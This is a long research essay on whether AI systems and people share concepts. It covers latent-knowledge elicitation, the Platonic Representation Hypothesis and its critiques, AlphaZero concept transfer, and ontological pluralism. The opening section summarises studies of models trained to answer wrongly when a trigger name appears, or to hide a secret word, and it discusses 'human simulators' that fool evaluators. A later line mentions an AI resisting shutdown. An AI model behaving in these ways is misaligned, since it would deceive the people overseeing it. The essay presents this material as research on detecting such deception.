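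Methods that use a model's internal activity have had some success. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to give systematically wrong answers whenever a certain name appeared in the prompt. For example, one model would accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high. The researchers then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that take this internal activity as input, on prompts where the model answered correctly. The correct answer and the model's answer were the same on those prompts, so a probe could have learned to detect either. On prompts that included the name, the probes mostly tracked the correct answer. The best method closed 89% of the gap between tracking the wrong answers and tracking the right ones, or 75% when the questions were harder than those used to train the probe.

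Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without stating it. They recovered the word both from the model's internal activity and from its outputs alone. These results are encouraging, but sums and English words are already human concepts, so the experiments didn't test whether a probe could translate a concept that the model represents in an unfamiliar way.

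More capable models also seem to report their beliefs more consistently. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests how well a single probability that a model states when asked predicts its other responses to a case, compared with a belief that researchers infer from many of its responses. For the best models, the stated probability achieves over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive performance, while weaker models do much worse. This is good evidence that what the best models say fits with what they do. But the researchers infer the belief from the model's responses, so a human simulator, which always answers as a person would, could pass the same test.

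*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a way to discourage simulation. Developers train the model with evaluators of varying quality and tell it how good each one is. Later, they ask it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. If the model has learned how answers should change as evaluators notice more, it may report things that no actual evaluator could check. But it may have learned only to imitate the best evaluator used in training, and developers couldn't tell the difference until a thief fooled that evaluator too.

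## Whether AI systems and humans share concepts

The theorem about natural latents concerns idealised agents, but researchers have also compared trained AI systems. A neural network turns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a long list of numbers, called its *representation* of that input. We can treat these numbers as the coordinates of a point. One network's coordinates can't be compared directly with another's, but we can check whether inputs that are close together in one network are also close together in the other.

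### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) compared 78 vision models of different designs. The models that did well on many visual tasks had similar representations, while the weaker models varied more. The paper then compared vision models, which received pictures from Wikipedia, with language models, which received only the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of the pictures.

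Huh and colleagues inferred that neural networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", whatever data they learn from. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, pictures and captions are shadows of the same world, and larger networks supposedly model that world more accurately.

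One reason to expect this is that fewer representations are good for many tasks than for a single task. Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical argument about networks that learn which observations tend to occur close together in time. For some training methods, the ideal similarity between two observations a and b is, apart from a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))].

Suppose that lightning and thunder each occur in 1% of minutes, and both occur in 0.5% of minutes. They occur together 50 times as often as they would by chance, so their similarity is log 50. If every event has exactly one picture and one description, the frequencies are the same for pictures as for descriptions, so a vision model and a language model will learn the same similarities.

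Real pictures and descriptions don't always convey the same information. Huh and colleagues doubt that words can fully convey what it is like to watch a total eclipse, and it is hard to see how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They found that more detailed captions made image and language models agree more, which suggests that missing information explains some of the difference between them.

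### Counting shared neighbours

Their main measure was *neighbour overlap*. Suppose we have captioned pictures of a dog, a wolf, a fox, a cat, a car and a bus. In the vision model, the dog's two nearest neighbours are the wolf and the fox. In the language model, they are the wolf and the cat. The models share one neighbour out of two, so the dog scores 0.5. The overall score is the average across all six pictures.

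A score of 0.5 would be only slightly above the 0.4 expected by chance. Each input has five possible neighbours, so each of the vision model's two has a 2 in 5 chance of being among the language model's two even if the models have nothing in common. In general, with n inputs and k neighbours, the chance level is k/(n − 1).

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures and ten neighbours, so their chance level was 10/1,023, or about 0.01. The highest score between vision and language models was about 0.16, which is 16 times chance but means that the models agreed on fewer than two neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining difference is noise or real disagreement.

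### How large networks can look alike by chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that similarity scores can rise as networks get bigger even if the networks have nothing in common.

One cause is *width*, which is how many numbers each representation contains. If the width is large and there are few inputs, some patterns in one network will match patterns in the other by chance. This affects measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all the inputs at once. CKA's chance level grows roughly in proportion to the width divided by the number of inputs. The chance level of neighbour overlap doesn't depend on width.

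The other cause is *depth*. A network produces a new representation at each layer, and researchers often report the score for whichever pair of layers matches best. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs to choose from, and two with 48 layers have 2,304. The more pairs there are, the higher the best score tends to be by chance.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that each picture has a random partner, and then repeat the whole calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers. Any similarity that remains is due to chance. They do this many times and find a threshold, τ, that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. If the original score is s, the calibrated score is

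(s − τ)/(1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. For example, a score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17.

They applied this method to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same kind of Wikipedia data as Huh and colleagues. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For another global measure, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for neighbour overlap it stayed at about 0.85. More capable language models matched the vision models more closely on which inputs were neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were.

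Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, on which networks converge only in which things they place near each other. This is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, because two networks can give each thing the same neighbours and still arrange things differently in other ways.

### Relations and distances

The contrast between local and global agreement may be misleading, because neighbour overlap ignores distances and CKA doesn't. The London Underground map correctly shows which stations are next to each other all over the city, but it distorts the distances between them, even between neighbouring stations. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that, similarly, different models' representations agree on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart they are.

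They counted the links that two models' *minimum spanning trees* had in common, as a global measure that ignores distances. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, directly or indirectly. After calibration, larger models generally shared more links, just as they shared more neighbours.

You and colleagues then gave less weight to a shared link or neighbour if the two models disagreed about its length. A 10% disagreement reduces the weight to 0.91 under the mildest of their three rules, to 0.39 under a stricter one, and to almost nothing under the strictest. Under these rules, the average neighbour score fell to 86%, 39% and 6% of its original value, and the average tree score fell to 83%, 35% and 6%. Stricter rules are bound to lower the scores, so it is more informative that the advantage of larger models also shrank, at both the local and the global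 scale.

However, a minimum spanning tree also depends heavily on local structure. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that it always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In their tests, these links made up about 88% of the links shared by the two models' trees, so the tree score mostly repeats the result of comparing each input's single nearest neighbour in the two models.

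Shi and colleagues also tested whether the models' distances differ only in scale, as Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures do. After finding the best conversion of that kind, they allowed any conversion that preserved the order of the distances, but this typically explained only about 0.1% more of the disagreement. The two arrangements therefore don't seem to be the same arrangement expressed in different notations.

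### Can calibration hide convergence?

Shi and colleagues' main objection to the Aristotelian hypothesis is that the calibration might remove a real global trend. When we shuffle the captions and pick the best pair of layers, we tend to pick the pair with the highest chance similarity, which may not be the pair where the networks really agree. If chance similarity in the selected layers grows faster than the original score, the calibrated score can fall even though the networks have not become less alike.

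They tested this in four families of language models. The table shows the correlation between a model's size and its CKA score with vision models.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend survived only in the Pythia family, where the original score grew faster than the chance level. But when Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers, either middle or final, calibration did not reverse the trend in any family. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. This seems right, though the OpenLLaMA and LLaMA-1 results each come from only three model sizes.

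Another of their results poses a problem for both hypotheses. Huh and colleagues trim extreme values before they compare representations. With trimming, the BLOOMZ correlations at the middle layer were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap, but without it they were −1.00 and −0.92. Since trimming can reverse the trend, we should be cautious about using the trend as evidence about the structure of reality.

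### Adding more pictures

With only 1,024 pictures, two models may agree on a picture's nearest neighbour because the collection has no closer match. If a picture shows a car and the collection contains only one other car, both models will probably pick that one. In a collection of millions, the vision model may pick a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model picks one of the same make.

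In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) increased the collection from 1,024 pictures to 15 million, and the overlap between vision and language models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. The overlap between vision and language models remained stable only when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours. So the two kinds of model seem to share broad categories but not the finer arrangement within them. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to an item's ten nearest neighbours being much closer to it in a larger collection. Even on this explanation, the two kinds of model still disagree about fine detail.

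Longer captions did not close the gap. Koepke and colleagues used an AI model to write descriptions of up to 500 words, but agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. On a measure that compares the order of all the distances, vision and language models reached only 51–58% of the agreement between two vision models. Koepke and colleagues compare the models to animals with different *Umwelten*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as a particular species perceives it, such as a tick's world of warmth or a bat's world of echoes.

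### Models that predict what happens next

Photographs and captions are static, whereas a world-model has to predict change. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained networks to predict what would happen in five simulated environments, including a maze and an object-pushing task. The networks all had the same design but received images through different vision models.

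Li and colleagues used one of the best predictors as a reference. Over ten rounds of training, two kinds of predictor became more like the reference in most environments. The similarity was not just inherited from the vision models, because the first round of training usually reduced it and later rounds often restored some of it. But predictors that used ResNet, an older type of vision model, remained unlike the reference.

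Plans based on the ResNet predictor succeeded only 26% of the time at the pushing task, against 90% for the reference. In the maze, they succeeded 76% of the time. The reference always succeeded there, but three larger predictors with representations much closer to the reference's succeeded only 72–74% of the time. This is a small piece of evidence that systems with differently organised representations can do about equally well at a task.

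### When do two systems have the same concept?

Even a perfect match between two arrangements would not prove that the systems have the same concepts. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies a problem Fodor raised about minds. Suppose dogs usually cause a certain internal state, but a horse in poor light sometimes causes it too. The state might represent dogs, in which case responding to the horse is a mistake, or it might represent dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light, in which case there is no mistake. We can't tell which just by recording what causes the state, or by comparing such recordings from two networks.

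Landau and Keren suggest looking at what the rest of the system does with the state. If the system uses it to decide when to put out dog food, and does badly when there is a horse outside, we have some reason to say the state represents dogs. Researchers would have to trace such uses inside each network, which is much harder than counting neighbours.

The problem is worse for disputes about what exists. A nihilist and a universalist who sorted photographs by similarity would both put armchairs next to sofas, so similar representations can't settle whether two systems have the same ontology. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) likewise accepts that representations align but calls the Platonic interpretation unmotivated.

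### Teaching grandmasters new chess concepts

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. According to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, researchers could still predict many human chess concepts accurately from the program's internal activity.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people lack. They define a concept as a unit of useful knowledge, and assume that AlphaZero encodes each one as a direction in the space of its internal numbers. To find such a direction, v, they compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred with worse sequences that it had considered. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the program's internal numbers at the same point in the better and worse sequences, they required that

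v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, so that the better sequence always scored at least as high. They chose the simplest direction that met this condition. For concepts that a player tries to avoid, they reversed the inequality.

Many of the candidate concepts were familiar or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn each concept from examples and then choose better moves in new positions. They also tested whether the concept could be reconstructed more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human games. Their 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, reports that the first test removed 97.6% of the candidates and the second removed 27.1% of the rest.

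In one example, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack the black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn or piece with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen and slowly regroups on the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues say such concepts are hard to name without oversimplifying, but they roughly describe this one as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board.

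Four top grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve positions based on the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves in example positions and tried new positions. They chose AlphaZero's moves more often after studying the examples. They learned from examples rather than definitions, much as Kuhn thought historians learn Aristotle's vocabulary.

This is good evidence that people can learn from a machine's internal representations, but four players are too few to show how reliably it works. The players may also have become better at guessing AlphaZero's style without acquiring a new concept. Schut and colleagues observe that the new concepts often combine familiar ones in ways that depart from traditional principles. The study doesn't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts are beyond human players, because they kept only concepts that another program could learn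 from examples.

### New words for machine concepts

Chess players could learn a machine's concepts without new vocabulary, but people who want to discuss or control those concepts may need words for them. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining words that are general enough to reuse but specific enough to convey something precise. People should be able to use these words both to teach machines human concepts and to learn the machines' own.

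Hewitt and colleagues demonstrated the idea with two new words, one that controlled the length of a language model's answers and one that made them more varied. Both are useful, but length and variety are already human concepts, so the demonstrations support the proposal to teach machines our concepts more than the proposal to learn theirs. People might also learn to repeat a word for an unfamiliar machine concept without understanding it, as someone could repeat the angels' word "flurg". We could test their understanding by asking them to predict when the machine will apply the word to new cases.

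### Does convergence count against pluralism?

Even if AI systems and people all ended up with the same concepts, that would not by itself show that there is only one legitimate framework, because the convergence could have other explanations. People took the photographs and wrote the captions, so a vision model and a language model may agree because both learned from human choices about what is worth recording. If two students copy from the same textbook, their agreement gives no extra reason to trust the textbook. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often try to build systems that reason as people do, and that the available hardware favours some designs over others.

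AlphaZero is a better test because it had no human games to copy. Human concepts appeared anyway, which suggests that some concepts are useful to any strong chess player. However, the rules of chess fix what the pieces are and what counts as winning, so AlphaZero and human players shared an ontology of pieces and squares before they developed any strategy.

Sider could argue that if independent learners converge on a concept, it probably matches the world's structure. This is plausible for a concept like "electron", but learners might also converge on whatever is easiest to learn or use. Almost everyone counts in tens, probably because we have ten fingers, but arithmetic in base twelve is just as correct.

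A lack of convergence would not vindicate pluralism either. The ResNet predictor differed from the others, but it also did worse at the pushing task. When a vision model groups cars by angle and a language model groups them by make, both groupings can be accurate, but they don't conflict, just as a taxonomist's and a fishmonger's ways of classifying fish don't.

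## How people and AI systems can reason across frameworks

People who classify things differently often have to make decisions together. A taxonomist and a fishmonger may have to agree on which fish to protect, and a wheelchair user may have to rely on an AI system's opinion about which cafés she can visit. They don't need a shared ontology for this, but they need a way to find out where they disagree.

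### Barring the disputed word

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, proposes a test for whether two people are arguing only about a word.

1. Bar the word that may be causing the trouble.
2. Look for a sentence without that word that they still disagree about, and that is part of the original dispute. It is part of the dispute if settling it either way would also settle the original question for reasonable people.
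3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was not just about the word. If there isn't, it probably was.

Chalmers borrows an example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves so that the trunk is always between them. Ann says the man goes round the squirrel, and Ben says he doesn't. They then agree not to use "go round". Ben accepts Ann's claim that the man was north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, and Ann accepts Ben's claim that the man was never behind it, so they have nothing left to argue about.

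Suppose an AI system tells a wheelchair user that a café is accessible, and she says it isn't. They then stop using the word "accessible". The system now says that she can get from the pavement to a table without help, and she replies that the ramp is too steep. This dispute is about the ramp, which someone can measure.

The test fails for the most basic words. Suppose the nihilist and the universalist replace "exist" with two new words. Only simples exist₁, while "There exists₂ a chair" means that there exist₁ simples arranged chairwise. They now agree about everything they can say, so the dispute looks verbal. But Chalmers makes an exception for cases where people have no other words for stating their disagreement. If "good" were the only moral word in a language, its speakers couldn't restate a moral disagreement without it, but they might still disagree. He thinks "ought" and "conscious"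 may be like this, and arguably "exist". The test therefore can't settle whether Hirsch is right that the dispute between the nihilist and the universalist is verbal.

*Chalmers’s Subscript Gambit, the Importance of Topics, and Lack of Control* objects that introducing new words with subscripts assumes that we control what our words mean. This is a practical problem with language models. A user can define "accessible₁" as "has a ramp no steeper than 1 in 12", but the model may still revert to the usual meaning of "accessible".

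### An argument about intelligence

AI researchers could apply the test to one of their own disputes. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) distinguishes realists, who think intelligence is a single capacity measurable in any system, from pluralists, who think it is many capacities that depend on their context. The two groups interpret the same findings differently.

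| Finding | Realists | Pluralists |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models do better on many tests | Models are approaching general intelligence | Developers have optimised for the tests |
| An ability appears suddenly as models grow | The models have crossed a real threshold | A pass mark has hidden gradual improvement |
| A model plans badly | Engineers can fix this | The model works in a fundamentally different way from people |

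Oldenburg and colleagues infer these assumptions from what researchers do and write, without asking them. Their main example is also weaker than it looks. It contrasts a 2023 paper that reported "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4 with a 2021 essay by Melanie Mitchell that doubted such claims. Given the date of her essay, Mitchell wasn't interpreting GPT-4's results.

The dispute is easier to see in a formula that they quote from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define an agent's intelligence as a weighted sum of its scores in every environment:

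Υ = Σ wᵢVᵢ,

where Vᵢ is the agent's score in environment i and wᵢ is that environment's weight. Suppose a desert ant scores 0.9 at finding its way in a desert and 0.1 in a forest, while a mouse scores 0.3 and 0.8. With equal weights, the mouse beats the ant by 0.55 to 0.50. If the desert has a weight of 0.8 and the forest 0.2, the ant wins by 0.74 to 0.40.

A realist and a pluralist can agree on all four scores. If they avoid the word "intelligence", they can still use experiments to find out whether practice at one task improves performance at others, and whether larger models will overcome a particular failure. Models released since GPT-4 can plan much longer pieces of work, which is evidence against the view that GPT-4's planning failures were permanent. But a pluralist can accept this and still deny that planning and navigation draw on a single capacity.

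Barring the word "intelligence" would also help with arguments about risk. Oldenburg and colleagues say that realists worry mainly about superintelligence, while pluralists worry about separate harms in areas such as criminal justice and employment. People don't need to decide what intelligence is before asking whether a system could copy itself to another computer and resist being shut down.

### Trading without agreeing

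People can sometimes cooperate without settling their disagreements. In *Trading Zone*, Peter Galison argues that physics consists of several cultures, such as those of theorists, experimenters and instrument makers. He compares their cooperation to trade between peoples who exchange fish for baskets. The traders have to agree on how many fish a basket is worth, but they may disagree completely about the wider meaning of fish and baskets. They can manage with a limited shared language, like the pidgins traders have developed in many parts of the world.

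During the Second World War, physicists and radio engineers worked together on radar at the Radiation Laboratory in Massachusetts. The equipment sent microwaves down hollow metal pipes. Physicists described the electric and magnetic fields inside the pipes, while radio engineers were used to thinking about circuits. The physicist Julian Schwinger helped by expressing his results as equivalent circuits.

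Suppose a metal plate partly blocks a pipe. A physicist works out the fields around it and tells an engineer to treat it as a coil connected across an ordinary electrical line. If the coil's impedance (its opposition to alternating current) equals the line's in size, the engineer can use her usual formula to calculate that the plate will reflect a fifth of the power. She can then redesign the pipe without solving any field equations.

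This example doesn't show that trade works between irreducible frameworks, because physicists can derive the equivalent circuit from the field equations. Some critics also doubt the comparison with trading peoples. Peoples who share a history and a way of life may not differ very deeply, and peoples who don't share these are unlike physicists who work in one laboratory.

Trade also works best when both sides can check what they are getting. A programmer can accept code from an AI system if it passes her tests, even if she doesn't know how the system represents the program. She would be less safe trading with the system that guards the diamond, because she can't tell whether its reports are true. A language for exchanging fish won't help if one people thinks the fish are sacred and wants the other to stop catching them.

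Successful trade also does not show that both frameworks are legitimate. Tym (2024), in *Indigenous Knowledge and Ontological Difference*, argues that people can accept knowledge from others whose ontology they entirely reject. For example, a doctor might learn from a healer that a certain bark reduces fever without believing that a spirit in the tree is responsible.

### Kinds in common

The philosopher David Ludwig thinks the ontologies of different communities partly overlap. He rejects both the view that all communities recognise the same kinds of plants and animals and the view that their ontologies are incommensurable. In *Transformative Transdisciplinarity*, Ludwig and El Hani apply the idea of partial overlap to standards of evidence and values as well as to ontologies.

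The Kalam people of Papua New Guinea recognise many of the same species as zoologists do. But their category *yakt* contains bats as well as most birds, and leaves out the cassowary, a large flightless bird. A zoologist and a Kalam hunter surveying the animals in a forest can agree on which animals are cassowaries and how many there are. If they try to count birds, the zoologist will include the cassowaries and the hunter may include the bats. They can avoid the problem by counting each species separately.

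This works less well when a decision depends on the categories they don't share. If a treaty protects "all birds", listing the species doesn't settle whether it protects bats. The Kalam also traditionally regard the cassowary as a kind of relative, so the hunter and the zoologist may pick out the same animals and still disagree about how people should treat them.

### One cassava, two classifications

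Two-Eyed Seeing is a principle from the Mi'kmaq, an Indigenous people of eastern Canada. It means seeing with one eye from the strengths of Indigenous knowledge and with the other from the strengths of Western knowledge, and using both eyes together. *A Formal Approach to Ontological Pluralism in Knowledge Representation through Framework-Mediated Classification* (Campos, D’Almeida and Campos, 2026) uses the principle to design a database.

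Campos and colleagues use the example of cassava, a root crop. To a botanist, it is a plant of the species *Manihot esculenta*, and to the Ashaninka, a people of the western Amazon, it is a relative with a soul. Campos and colleagues want neither to dismiss the Ashaninka account as a mere belief nor to list a botanical cassava and an Ashaninka cassava as two separate things.

Their model therefore has three levels:

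- the *referent*, which is whatever both communities are talking about
- the types that each framework supplies, such as "biological plant" and "spiritual plant being"
- a record of which framework defines which type.

If a user asks the database what cassava is, it returns both "biological plant, according to Western science" and "spiritual plant being, according to Ashaninka cosmology". The database doesn't contradict itself, because it labels each answer with its framework. The user can also ask for the answer from just one framework.

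Campos and colleagues admit that the design loses something in practice. RDF, a standard format for data on the web, treats each statement as true without qualification. Wikidata, a large public database, lets editors attach qualifiers to statements, but the qualifiers still don't properly separate the referent from the frameworks. Campos and colleagues didn't enter their data into Wikidata, and they modeled Ashaninka thought without consulting any Ashaninka people.

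The harder problem is that recording each framework's claims gives no reason to think the frameworks are equally good. The database could also record that the earth is a disc, according to flat-earthers. A botanist can accept every entry and still think the Ashaninka are wrong.

The neutral referent is also contentious. Campos and colleagues cite the anthropologist Mario Blaser, who studied a dispute between the Innu of Canada and a provincial government. The government talked about caribou and the Innu about *atîku*, and Blaser thinks these are different though related things. If he is right, a model that starts from one shared referent is not neutral between the two sides.

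Ludwig and El Hani call the idea of two knowledge systems a myth. A botanist and an Ashaninka farmer probably agree about much, such as when to harvest cassava, and neither's knowledge should be treated as isolated from the other's. People can also combine frameworks without a formal model. For example, Canela gardeners in Brazil care for their crops as parents care for children, and this traditional approach coexists with newer ones.

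### One ontology for many users

Two people who disagree can notice that they do, but when millions of people use the same AI system, they may take its way of sorting things for the only one. In *Ontologies in Design*, Haghighi, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined several systems for assumptions about how to sort things.

Stanford University's *To explore AI bias, researchers pose a question* recounts how Nava Haghighi asked ChatGPT for a picture of a tree and got a trunk and branches, without the roots she had imagined. When she added that she was from Iran, it produced stereotypical Iranian patterns and a desert, but still no roots. The roots appeared only when she wrote that everything in the world is connected.

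The missing roots are weak evidence about ontology. Most pictures of trees leave out the roots because they are underground, and someone who draws a tree without roots isn't denying that it has any. The pictures do show that when Haghighi told the system where she came from, it gave her a caricature instead of the tree she wanted.

Haghighi and colleagues also asked four chatbots (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Copilot and Bard) 14 questions. When asked what a human is, the chatbots described a biological individual. Bard mentioned humans as interconnected beings only when asked to consider non-Western philosophies. The chatbots tended to list Western traditions separately, such as rationalist or humanist, but often lumped others together as "Indigenous ontologies" or "African ontologies".

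The researchers asked each chatbot each question only once, and describe the exercise as a probe rather than an audit. The companies have since replaced all four models. A chatbot's statements about its own ontology may also reveal little about how it works.

Their analysis of *Generative Agents*, a simulation of 25 characters, is more convincing because they could read the code. Each character retrieves memories according to how recent, relevant and important they are, and a language model scores their importance. The developers expected a break-up to score highly and breakfast to score low. The program also never updates a character's initial description, so even a fire in a character's kitchen can't change who that character is. The program's design therefore limits what a person can be in the simulation, regardless of what the characters say.

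Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, is concerned with who gets to choose such categories. He uses the term *ontological flattening* when four conditions hold:

- the meaning of a concept is disputed or depends on context
- an AI system reduces it to a fixed category or measure
- the system's records hide the disagreement or treat it as noise
- the people affected have no effective way to challenge the category.

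A system that applies the label "safe street" unfairly is biased in the ordinary sense, but Mushkani also asks who decided that safety should be a single label.

He illustrates the idea with three projects. In one, community groups suggested 634 ideas about good public spaces, which workshops reduced to six criteria, including comfort and safety. Participants then made 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images, and majority votes helped determine what an image generator learned. Suppose two people prefer a square with steps and a third, who uses a wheelchair, prefers one with a ramp. Majority voting trains the generator to favor the steps, without recording why the third person preferred the ramp.

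People preferred the trained generator's images more often than the original's, though they frequently had no preference. Mushkani accepts that the training worked by this measure, but objects that it discarded information about why people disagreed.

All three projects are his own earlier work on cities, and he presents them as illustrations. He also interviewed 11 experts, but used the interviews only to refine his concepts. He proposes an audit that checks, among other things, whether affected people can change a system's categories, but he hasn't tested whether the audit improves any system.

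His fourth condition is about power, so even a perfectly accurate category can count as flattened if officials impose it. A community could also vote for a category that describes its streets badly. Giving people a say in the categories may be fair, but it doesn't ensure that the resulting framework is legitimate in the sense pluralists care about.

### A meeting point

*Constituting What Counts* (2026) proposes a division of labour between people and AI systems. People decide which lasting things there are, such as patients, beds and medicines. The system works out what is happening to them, such as a patient getting worse. The proposal gives people this role because they are accountable for what happens and live in the situation. It doesn't assume that machines can't identify things.

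In a hospital, this would make the system's reports easier to check, since they would all be about things the staff recognise. But the staff could miss something important. If the system found that patients with one diagnosis had two different diseases, it would need to suggest a new category, and the staff would have to decide whether to accept it. The border between things and processes is also unclear, since a doctor might treat an infection as a thing to remove or a process to stop. The proposal also leaves open who decides what to track, and a hospital's managers, nurses and patients may want to track different things.

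### Could a system simply learn our framework?

One objection is that none of this machinery is necessary. Historians can learn Aristotle's vocabulary without translating it, and language models learn from human writing, so a capable system could presumably learn to use our vocabulary. Even older chatbots could describe some unfamiliar frameworks when asked. For example, Bard and GPT-4 both mentioned Asase Yaa, the earth mother of Akan cosmology.

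We could test whether an AI system can learn how a group uses a word. Suppose a group of wheelchair users rates 100 streets for accessibility. We show the system 50 of the ratings and ask it to predict the rest. If its predictions match members' ratings as often as the members agree with one another, it has learned to apply the word "accessible" about as well as a new member could.

Another of Mushkani's projects comes close to this test. Twelve people labelled 100 street scenes on 30 questions, and seven models then answered the same questions. The models' average scores ranged from 0.16 to 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement with the human labels. The models received no examples to learn from, so their low scores may not mean that they can't use our framework. They did better on questions about visible features and on questions where people agreed more. On some questions, the people disagreed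 with one another more than they would have by chance, so there was no shared usage to learn.

Passing the test wouldn't guarantee honesty, because the human simulator from the diamond example would pass too. A system could also apply "accessible" perfectly in conversation while pursuing a goal that it represents in some other way.

The counter-view is most plausible as a claim about ability. *Constituting What Counts* points to evidence that language models are brittle on tasks with unfamiliar ontologies, but better models may overcome this. Even a system that had mastered every human framework would have to choose one when a user didn't specify, and users are unlikely to ask for a framework they have never heard of.

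A system that used only human concepts would also be less useful in some ways. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves learned from it because some of its ideas were new to them.
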